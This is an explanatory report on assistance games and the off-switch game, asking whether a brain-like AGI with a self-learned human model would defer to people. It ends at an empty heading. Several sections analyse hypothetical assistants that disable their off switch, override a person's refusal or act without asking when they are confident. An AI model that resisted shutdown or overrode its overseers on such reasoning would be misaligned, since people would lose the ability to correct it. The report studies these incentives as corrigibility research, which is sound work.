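# Assistance games for a brain-like agent that learns its own model of the human

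## What are an assistance game and a brain-like agent?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works on behalf of a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. A human and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The assistant has to work it out, mostly by watching the human. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the original formal version, usually shortened to CIRL, as a definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine's objectives to match those of the people around it.

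A brain-like agent is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that could do any intellectual work people can do) that learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, described the idea in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts that he was still revising in 2026. Such an agent would learn its own model of the world, including people, and would get its motives from a small piece of code that programmers write. It depends on the details of both the agent and the assistance game whether the agent could play the assistant's part, and whether it would then keep deferring to people.

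### The assistance game

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen, with higher numbers for better things. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring someone's reward function from a record of their behaviour, usually on the assumption that they acted optimally or nearly so. It is the reverse of planning, which starts with a reward function and works out which actions to take.

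Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning on a person and having a machine pursue the inferred reward function. First, a machine that watches someone on a weekday morning may correctly infer a strong desire for coffee, and if it adopts that reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by making the machine's objective to maximize the human's reward. The second, deeper problem is that the standard method assumes the human does the task as if nobody were watching. People who know that a machine is learning from them behave differently: they explain, slow down, and show it where the spare coffee is.

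An assistance game makes room for both corrections. Take an assistant that tidies the living room of a person whose taste it does not know. Some people want every surface clear, and others want their books and glasses within reach. The game has these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the living room |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world; s is the current one | Where every book, cup and letter lies |
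| A_H, A_R | The actions open to the human and to the assistant | Shelving a thing, or setting it out within reach |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | A shelved book usually stays put; a tall stack sometimes topples |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters; θ is the true one | Every balance between clear surfaces (θ = 1) and things at hand (θ = 0) |
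| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward, the same for both players | How good this evening's arrangement is for a person with taste θ |
| P₀(s, θ) | The prior over starting states and reward parameters | How the room may look at first, and how common each taste is |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much a pleasant room next week counts beside one tonight |

The game begins with a draw from the prior P₀, which sets the state of the room and the value of θ. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both see the room, act, and see what the other did. Both receive the reward, but the assistant never observes it. Its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, may depend only on the history of states and actions. The assistant can therefore learn about θ only from the human's actions and, if rooms and tastes are correlated in the prior, from the starting state.

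Suppose that the assistant's current belief is b(θ), a probability for each possible taste. When it sees the human take action a_H, it updates by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a_H | s, θ)

The last factor is the probability that a person with taste θ would do that in that situation. This is the human model, and it does not come from the observation itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through a small example about paperclips and staples, and the same numbers can be used for the living room. If p is the number of things shelved and q the number set out within reach, the reward is θp + (1 − θ)q. The human goes first and has time to shelve two things, set out two, or do one of each. The assistant then works alone and can shelve 90 things, set out 90, or do 50 of each. It starts with a uniform belief over θ from 0 to 1. People with θ below 1/3 are assumed to set out both things, those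 above 2/3 to shelve both, and those in between to do one of each. If the human sets out both, the assistant learns that θ is between 0 and 1/3. It will learn nothing more, so it does best to act as though θ were the mean of that range, 1/6. Setting out 90 things then has an expected reward of 75, compared with 50 for doing 50 of each and 15 for shelving 90.

In the same example, the human has a reason to teach the assistant. A human who ignored the assistant would set out one of each kind only at θ = 0.5, because at any other value setting out two of the more valuable kind gives a higher immediate reward. At θ = 0.49, two of that kind give 1.02 and one of each gives 1. But an assistant that expects the human to ignore it will take the first choice as a sign that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and set out 90 more of the same kind, for a true reward of 45.9. After the second choice it will split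 its work evenly, for a reward of 50. By choosing one of each, the human therefore loses 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from the assistant's work. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, the human sets out one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, because the total reward of 51 is then higher than the 92θ or 92(1 − θ) from making only one kind.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, even though neither goal is written into their objectives. This complicates building such systems, because a sensible human will depart from the behaviour that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes.

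#### The game as planning under partial observation

The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, all known to the planner. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the planner cannot observe the whole state, so it keeps a probability distribution over the unobserved part and uses that distribution to plan.

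Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any CIRL game can be recast as a POMDP with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who does not know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a lookup table that lists an action for each possible taste. The coordinator's hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of room states times the number of possible tastes. For example, a thousand room arrangements and ten tastes give ten thousand hidden states. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ.

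This makes the problem easier to solve. In the general problem of two cooperating players with private information, the hidden state must include each player's whole history of observations, and the known worst-case amount of computation is doubly exponential. Here the only private information is θ, which removes one exponential. The remaining problem can still be very hard, because each lookup table for the human counts as a single action and there are a great many possible tables. The coordinator is also a fiction, because an engineer can program an assistant to follow its half of a joint plan but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, cannot program the person.

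In a later interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell called the 2016 game the simplest base case of a broader class that includes the off-switch game, where the human can shut the assistant down. He said the real situation involves many people and rewards that change over time. He also described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool, and did not think that designing today's systems as solutions to such games would by itself do much to reduce the largest risks. He explained that such a system has to track its uncertainty about objectives, and that inference methods at the time were not good enough to do this for a machine capable enough to be dangerous.

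### The brain-like agent

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. In his account, more than 90% of it by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs start out random and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up the rest, which he calls the Steering Subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, he compares its contents to the "business logic" in company software, which consists of specific rules for specific needs, such as getting goosebumps when cold. The Steering Subsystem also sends training signals to the learning part, and Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason a squirrel's cortex learns squirrel things and a human's learns human things.

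An engineered version would have a world model, a planner, a set of thought assessors and a reward module. The reward module replaces the Steering Subsystem, and programmers can write whatever they like in it. Byrnes speaks of a "reward function slot" in the source code. *Big picture of motivation*, the sixth post, describes the cycle in which the parts work together. If such an agent were in the same living room, its programmers might have written code that rewards it for a pleased tone of voice.

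1. The planner, drawing on the world model, settles on a thought, such as "I am going to shelve these books". A thought in this sense can be a plan, a memory or a perception, and the world model limits which thoughts are possible.
2. The thought assessors score the thought. Each one is a learned function that predicts a single signal in the reward module. One might predict a pleased voice, another a flat battery. Byrnes supposes that a human brain has hundreds or thousands of them.
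3. The reward module takes in this scorecard, together with direct readings from microphone and battery, and returns an overall verdict on the thought. Byrnes calls the verdict valence.
4. If the valence is strongly positive, the thought persists, drives the motors and brings on further thoughts. If it is strongly negative, the planner drops the thought and tries another.
5. All the learned parts then adjust. The assessors compare their predictions with the signals that the reward module went on to produce, which is ordinary supervised learning. The planner gets better at producing thoughts that earn a good verdict, and the world model gets better at predicting what the senses will deliver.

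The scorecard exists because code that someone wrote in advance cannot read concepts that the agent had yet to form.

Byrnes calls all this model-based reinforcement learning, in a "minimal and literal" sense. The agent learns from consequences, as a child learns from touching a hot stove, and it also uses its model to foresee consequences before it acts. He does not claim that this matches the textbook versions, where the reward depends only on states and actions, as it does in the assistance game. The reward in his picture of the brain also depends on what the animal is thinking.

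The rest of this report distinguishes reward, value and desire. *Reward* is what the code in the reward module computes, such as a positive number when the person says thank you in a pleased voice. *Value* is a learned prediction. If the person said thank you after the agent shelved books, a thought assessor may give a high score to the thought of shelving books the next morning, before the agent has touched anything. That score may be wrong, since the person may have been thanking the agent for something else. (In *Conclusion*, the last post of the series, Byrnes describes the thought assessors as "roughly, RL value function", where RL is reinforcement learning.) A *desire* attaches to a concept in the world model. If the concept "clear table" has acquired a high value, the agent wants clear tables and will make plans to get them, including plans that no programmer had in mind. Byrnes gives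 the human example of hunger, an innate drive that leads, through learning, to an explicit wish to go to McDonald's for lunch.

Reward and value are less separate in his model than these definitions suggest. The verdict in step 3 can be the assessor's own guess, which the reward module leaves unchanged, or a figure that the module substitutes because it has better information. Byrnes gives the example of an animal short of salt. It has learned to expect something bad in a certain situation. But another assessor predicts the taste of salt, and the innate circuitry, which detects the shortage, replaces the learned guess with a positive verdict. The hand-written part can thus change what the agent wants before any new learning takes place.

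### How far to trust the picture

No such agent exists. Byrnes describes the brain's algorithm as a "yet-to-be-invented" variation on model-based reinforcement learning, and he presents his neuroscience as what he currently believes, without claiming consensus. A sympathetic essay in the magazine *Asterisk* calls the theory "far from validated in its details", but cites supporting evidence from Fei Chen and colleagues. They reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect a large stock of hardwired rules to require many cell types in those regions, so the finding fits Byrnes's account of the Steering Subsystem, but it doesn't establish whether the cortex starts with as little knowledge as he thinks.

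That last point is the contested one. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes gives what he calls a caricatured roundup of the camps. He counts the connectionist Randall O'Reilly on his side, along with Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George. He lists as opponents the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, and anyone who speaks of "evolutionary pretraining". They hold that much of what the cortex can do is innate, either as specialised modules or as something like a network that evolution has already trained. Byrnes accepts that the genome sets the learning rules, the architecture and the settings of the learning algorithm, but denies that it supplies the content.

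The evidence on whether the cortex starts with innate content is hard to interpret. Neurons in the visual cortex of animals raised with their eyelids sewn shut still respond selectively to edges at particular angles, which suggests that some content is innate. But spontaneous waves of activity in the retina may have trained those neurons before any light arrived, and blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex. The dispute matters less to an engineer than to a neuroscientist, because an engineer can start a network from random values however the cortex starts. The brain is still a reason to expect such a network to reach human competence, though a weaker one if evolution supplied much of the cortex's content.

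Byrnes also holds that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, will not grow into agents of this kind, and that AGI will need a different design. He argues that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, so they cannot go beyond existing human knowledge the way human societies do. For example, he says today's models fail "wildly, comically" at founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He was judging the models available when he wrote, and later ones could overturn that judgement. According to an essay in *Asterisk*, many AI researchers think that sufficiently large language models may not need continual learning or an explicit world model, in which case Byrnes's model of the brain would have little relevance to AI safety. Everything that follows about brain-like agents therefore concerns what would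 happen if someone built one.

### What the game needs and the agent lacks

The designer of the game writes down Θ, the list of things the human might want, and P(a_H | s, θ), the way a person with each of those wants would behave, so the assistant does not have to learn either. The tidying assistant could infer something about the human's taste from two books on a table only because its designer had told it that tastes run from 0 to 1 and how people at each point on that scale tend to behave.

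A brain-like agent has no such list or formula. It may come to know the person in the living room better than any equation would capture, but that knowledge lies among concepts it formed for itself, and the programmers' code doesn't refer to any of them. The reward also works differently. The assistant in the game maximises a quantity it never observes, and it stays uncertain about θ for as long as the human's behaviour leaves room for doubt. In a brain-like agent, the reward module has to compute an actual number at every moment, from code that is already in the slot. Byrnes's table of things that programmers might put there includes a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, with a note that no one knows how to implement it.

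## Why would an agent unsure of its reward defer to a human?

Suppose the tidying assistant is about to put a stack of old letters in the recycling. It thinks the person probably regards them as clutter, but it could be wrong, and the person can stop it with an off switch. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to keep people away from that switch, even without a built-in wish to survive, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell, who helped to create the assistance game, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An assistant in an assistance game has the person's own reward as its goal, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can give it a reason to leave the switch alone.

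### The off-switch game

The assistant has one action in view, here recycling the letters. It moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once. This covers disabling the switch and any other way of getting round the person. The payoff is U, the worth of the action to the person.
2. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
3. It can announce its plan and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

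As in any assistance game, both players share the payoff and only the person knows U. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents this as the second half of a short assistance game, with U equal to the reward parameter θ. The person first does something informative, and the assistant updates its belief and then chooses among the three options.

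Assume for now that the person always chooses rightly, and so allows the action when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting then pays U if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, which is max(U, 0). Its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over the assistant's belief. An assistant that does not wait has only its average estimate to go on. It acts if E[U] is positive and otherwise switches itself off, so it expects max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is the difference:

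gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from deferring, E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0), is never negative. Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, its average is at least the larger of E[U] and 0. If the assistant is certain that U equals some number u, both terms are max(u, 0) and the gain is zero. The gain is also zero if the assistant doesn't know how good the action is but is sure that it does no harm, because the person would never intervene. The gain is positive whenever the assistant gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

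For the letters, say that recycling them is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Choice | The letters are clutter (0.6) | The person wants them (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting gains 4 over acting, which is exactly the harm that the person can be expected to prevent (0.4 × 10).

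The assistant gains by waiting because the person's decision depends on U. Uncertainty alone would not make it wait. If it could never learn more about U, it would behave as if it knew the action to be worth exactly 2, and it would recycle the letters. It would also have no incentive to wait if the switch went off for reasons unrelated to U. For example, if a power cut stopped the assistant half the time, waiting would be worth 1, while acting would be worth 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the benefit of waiting to a theorem in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice.

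Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that the original analysis was not fully worked out as a game. In their version, the human sends the assistant a set of choices, and the assistant uses a standard machine-learning method to estimate the human's utility from them. In their running example, a person compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the assistant then proposes a new recipe. Like the original analysis, they conclude that an assistant leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. They also find that the human has no incentive to lie.

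All of this assumes that the agent is trying to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting an agent to do that as a difficult open problem. An agent rewarded for something else could be very unsure what people want and still have no reason to ask them. The same is true of a brain-like agent unless its reward module somehow gives it the right objective.

### When the human makes mistakes

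Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a human who sometimes errs, but less often as the stakes rise. They assume that the assistant's belief about U follows a bell curve. The gain from waiting is then a benefit minus a loss. The benefit grows with the spread of the assistant's belief and with how closely the person's approval follows the true worth of the action. The loss is what the assistant would expect from a switch that went off at random, which is the size of its average estimate times the chance that the person overrules it. An assistant with serious doubts will therefore defer even to a fairly unreliable person, but it needs a more reliable one as its confidence grows. They give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who should not get a switch.

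The letters example shows how much human error an unsure assistant will tolerate. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, regardless of what the letters are worth. Waiting then yields 6 − 10e, because each wrong answer either forfeits a gain of 10 or allows a loss of 10. Acting yields 2, so waiting is better as long as e is below 0.4, and the assistant should wait even for someone who is wrong a third of the time.

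Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled an assistant whose customers differ in taste and each give it a noisy indication of what they want. The assistant was most useful to its customers when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and more so when it had more actions to choose from. An assistant with no idea what the person wants cannot pick a sensible plan to propose.

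### Neth's objections

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the result depends on strong assumptions. The assistant must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation (following Bayes' rule). The human's decision must also reveal their actual preferences without error.

The requirements on choice and updating come from the theorem about free information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Some agents that do not maximise expected utility will turn down free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as in a decision theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended, may turn it down because evidence can mislead. Agents that work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also avoid information. Even an expected-utility maximiser will sometimes avoid information if it gives any probability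 to updating wrongly. Neth expects advanced agents to have such doubts about themselves, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction.

One could reply that designers should build only agents that maximise expected utility. Neth considers this reasonable but sees a drawback, since many people care about risk and ambiguity and may want their assistants to do the same. The designers of a brain-like agent might not have the choice, because Byrnes's account does not guarantee that the agent's planning and learning would follow the textbook rules. But Neth shows only that agents of these kinds would refuse to learn in some situations, not that an assistant would often face such situations when deciding whether to consult a person.

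Neth's objection about misleading answers is more damaging, because it applies even to an agent that chooses and learns perfectly. He adapts an example from Russell, in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer is always right, asking her first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, which is only 0.5 more. But her answer might mislead Rob, because it mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. A mistaken "no" forfeits 45 on average, and a mistaken "yes" loses 5 on average. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. Neth can construct a similar case for any error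 rate above zero by making Rob more confident that Alice would like the hotel.

In this example, Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could then ignore it, and at an error rate of 2% it would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring differs from learning because it commits Rob to do as Alice says. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related way for an agent to learn without deferring. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide.

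A defender can answer that Rob is right to book, because if Alice's "no" is more likely to be a slip than a real objection, overriding it serves her better than obeying it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never held that an assistant should obey people however unreliable they are, as the toddler example makes clear. Hadfield-Menell proves in his dissertation, for a related model, that an assistant can outperform a person only by disobeying orders. The 1.2% figure also depends on assuming that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a hotel she would love as about one she would barely notice. If her errors were mostly about hotels that hardly mattered to her, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, each would do less harm and Rob could tolerate more of them.

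Neth agrees that overriding Alice is rational from Rob's point of view, and that it looks fine from outside if Rob began with reasonable beliefs. But if Rob began with a strange prior, the same reasoning could lead it to ignore Alice when she was right. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, but writing down the correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. Neth illustrates the risk with another example from Russell, in which Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and is confident enough to proceed without asking anyone.

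A defender might also say that such failures would be rare. Neth answers that one irreversible mistake could be enough, and that misleading signals about preferences are common in ordinary life. His argument succeeds against a guarantee of deference, which Russell had hoped would be a step towards "provably beneficial AI". It is much less effective against the weaker claim that doubt gives an assistant some incentive to defer. That incentive is strong in the letters case and weak in the hotel case because the assistant holds different beliefs before it asks.

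### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It keeps the assistant's three options, the shared payoff and a perfectly rational human, but each player sees only part of the situation.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code unrun is worth 0, and running it is worth:

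| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running it is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average is 2, so she agrees. Their expected payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The expected payoff rises to 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. So even though the assistant is unsure, the person is rational and both want the same thing, the assistant does best by acting without asking her half the time.

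Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, it is optimal for the assistant always to wait, even if there are facts that neither of them knows. They also prove that it is optimal for the assistant never to wait if it knows everything the human knows. The first result covers the original off-switch game, because the assistant in that game has no private information.

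Between these extremes, better information for the human can reduce deference. In a variant of the file game, the operating system has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and there are two types of code. If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, for an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking and wait only with the other, riskier type, for an expected payoff of 4/3. The whole number lets her judge the riskier code more precisely, but only if she can infer from being asked that the assistant has that type. Garber and colleagues also construct a game in which an assistant that knows less waits less. These reversals also occur when the human decides only from what she can see for herself, without inferring anything from being asked.

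The obvious remedy is for the assistant to report what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if it can communicate everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again. In the original file game, the person would then run the code only in the two good cases, and the expected payoff would be 2. Partial communication is less reliable. They construct games in which adding one message to the assistant's vocabulary changes its behavior from always waiting to almost never waiting. The remedy is therefore weakest for a machine that perceives far more than it could explain to a person, and this is also the kind of machine people would most want to be able to switch off.

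An optimal policy in these games is by definition the one that best serves the shared payoff, so the person in the file game is better off with an assistant that sometimes bypasses her. Garber and colleagues still see a reason for concern, because a payoff function may leave out part of what a person cares about, and an assistant might then avoid shutdown to maximise an incomplete payoff. They leave open how often real situations resemble their examples.

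Their results, like the original one, assume that asking doesn't reduce the reward. They credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the original result needs this assumption. In the letters example, the assistant would still wait unless interrupting the person reduced the reward by more than 4. In the hotel example, Rob would book without asking if asking reduced the reward by just over 0.5, even if Alice never gave a wrong answer.

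## What must the agent know about the human, and can that be learned?

When a person stops the tidying assistant from recycling a stack of letters, the assistant learns about θ only because it expects people to stop bad plans more often than good ones. That expectation is part of its human model, and everything else it learns about θ depends on the same model.

### Reading behaviour through a human model

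When the person takes action a in state s, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as before. With the assumed human policy π_H written in, the rule is:

P(θ | a, s) = P(a | s, θ, π_H) × P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(a | s, θ′, π_H) × P(θ′)

The sum in the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The assumed policy alone determines the likelihood, P(a | s, θ, π_H). If the assistant assumed that people put books down at random, the action would be equally likely under every θ, and the assistant's belief would never change however long it watched.

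The usual choice is the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward that a person with taste θ can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. β sets how reliably people choose the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. In between, they make mistakes that lose a little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

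Suppose there are two possible tastes, θ = 1 for clear surfaces and θ = 0 for things at hand, and that putting a book in the right place is worth 1 and in the wrong place 0. Seeing the person shelve a book then multiplies the assistant's odds on θ = 1 by e^β, where β is how careful the assistant assumes people are. Starting from even odds, the same observation raises its confidence in θ = 1 to 73% if it assumes β is 1 and to 95% if it assumes β is 3.

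The same act can also imply different values of θ, depending on what the assistant assumes about people. In the earlier example, a person shelves one thing and sets out another. An assistant that assumes people ignore it would conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, while one that assumes they are teaching it would conclude only that θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Systematic biases cause much wider gaps. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An assistant that knows people underestimate how long work takes will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An assistant that explains everything by people's preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and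 delete the draft so that the student can write it again. The noisily rational model cannot be used to decide between these explanations, because it cannot represent people's tendency to make errors about time that mostly run in one direction.

A bias can even help an assistant that knows about it. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a person chooses a path near a hole. A rational person steers away from the hole whatever θ is, so their path reveals nothing about θ. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which gives the assistant information about θ.

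### Experts and teachers on a grid

In the paper that introduced the game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to compare a human who gives expert demonstrations with one who teaches. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, then the assistant starts from a random square and steers alone. The reward on each square is a weighted sum of features, where θ is the list of weights, each between −1 and 1. Each feature is strongest at a centre that both players know and fades with distance. The assistant uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes the human is noisily optimal and that the human acts as if alone.

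The expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the assistant learns where the highest reward is and little else. The teacher chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward collected along the path. In the second, φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the total that the assistant would expect from someone with taste θ. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be clear. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the teacher visits both areas of high reward, and the assistant infers a much better map.

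They tested both kinds of human on 500 random values of θ, with either 3 or 10 features. The assistant did better with the teacher on all three measures: how much reward it lost by not knowing θ, how far its inferred rewards were from the true ones, and how much the behaviour implied by the inferred rewards differed from that implied by the true ones. The teacher's advantage on the last two measures was larger with 3 features, presumably because θ was easier to teach with fewer features.

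The assistant wrongly assumed that the teacher was acting as if alone, yet it learned more than it would have from a teacher who was. But the simulated teacher knew exactly how the assistant would interpret each path, and a real person would have to guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied the assistant's equivalent of β and found that the assistant lost least at intermediate values. When β was too low, the assistant learned nothing from the path. When it was too high, the assistant expected the same path from people with many different tastes, so the human couldn't show it which tastes were theirs.

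### Many planners and rewards fit the same behaviour

If a fixed human model is likely to be wrong, the assistant could try to learn the model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to learn both. They describe a person with a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair fits the person's behaviour if p(R) equals π, the person's actual policy. They assume that the assistant already knows π perfectly, so it can predict everything the person would do and further observation would not help.

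Even then, every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that produces π regardless of the reward. The likelihood of the behaviour given a reward function is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p)

It has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior over planners. If an assistant cannot narrow down R at all, then whatever policy it follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

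The standard remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. Take a person who wants clear tables but is usually too tired in the evening to shelve her books. All of these pairs predict her behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about her |
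|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but hampered by tiredness | Clear tables | She wants to tidy and often fails |
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants every single thing she does, slips included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |
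| The sensible but tired planner, applied to the negative of its reward | The negative of clear tables | She wants clutter and keeps working against it |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle rows degenerate pairs. A program can build any of them from π in a few extra lines. Running the planner on the reward produces π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π, and the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The bottom row differs from the top row only by two minus signs, so it is about as complex. But if an assistant believed the bottom row, it would do the worst thing possible for her.

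Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must contain facts about her biases that her behaviour does not settle. For example, people's willingness to pay for goods shifts after they see an irrelevant number, and a full account would have to include the size of the shift and why it seems larger for chocolate than for wine. The rest of their argument depends on measuring complexity in a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-character name. But designing such a language would require knowing the sensible pair already, and the bottom row is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

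Other ambiguities in inferring rewards are milder. Doubling every reward changes nothing that matters, and watching an optimal person in more environments can resolve others. But more observation does not help separate a person's wants from her failings. A brain-like agent could learn a world model that predicts her extremely well, and that accuracy would still give it no basis for telling the two apart. Yet people make such judgements about each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what is reasonable to want and to do, that they did not learn from observation alone.

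### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to find out how few assumptions would be enough in practice. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the assistant knows what the person wanted in some of those tasks or the person is close to optimal. They modeled the person's planner with a neural network that imitates a standard planning method. When some rewards were known, they trained the network to reproduce the person's choices in those tasks and then used it to infer rewards in the others. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the guessed rewards together.

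They tested this on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One demonstrator was optimal and five had biases. Two of the five overvalued immediate rewards, one of them without foreseeing its own temptation and the other planning around it. One looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version. Every method got 8,000 demonstrations, and where the assistant knew some of the rewards, it knew them for 7,000. The score is the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. Averaged over each group of six, the results were:

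| How the assistant models the person | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes a noisily rational person | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, starts near optimal and learns the rest | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, assumes an optimal person | 96 | 48 | 72 |

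Learning the planner was the safer choice overall. It did especially well on noisy people who overvalued immediate rewards. With known rewards, it scored about 98% or 99% on them, compared with 77% and 75% for the network that assumed noisy rationality. But when the demonstrators had no noise, it did no better on average than assuming optimality, and an exact planner that assumed optimality beat it by nine points, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. In these grids, the neural network's inaccuracy as a planner lowered performance more than most of the biases did. Shah and colleagues concluded that assistants would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data, at least until better trainable planners existed.

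Shah and colleagues also removed the near-optimal starting point, and the score fell from 86% to about 3%. This is the Armstrong and Mindermann problem in practice. Without that starting point, nothing favours the explanation that a person pursues a reward over the explanation that they avoid its negative. The demonstrators were all simulated, and the method assumes that a person has the same biases in every task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. Larger systems have since learned human models from much more data, but they too need an assumption that connects behaviour to wants.

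### Small errors in the human model

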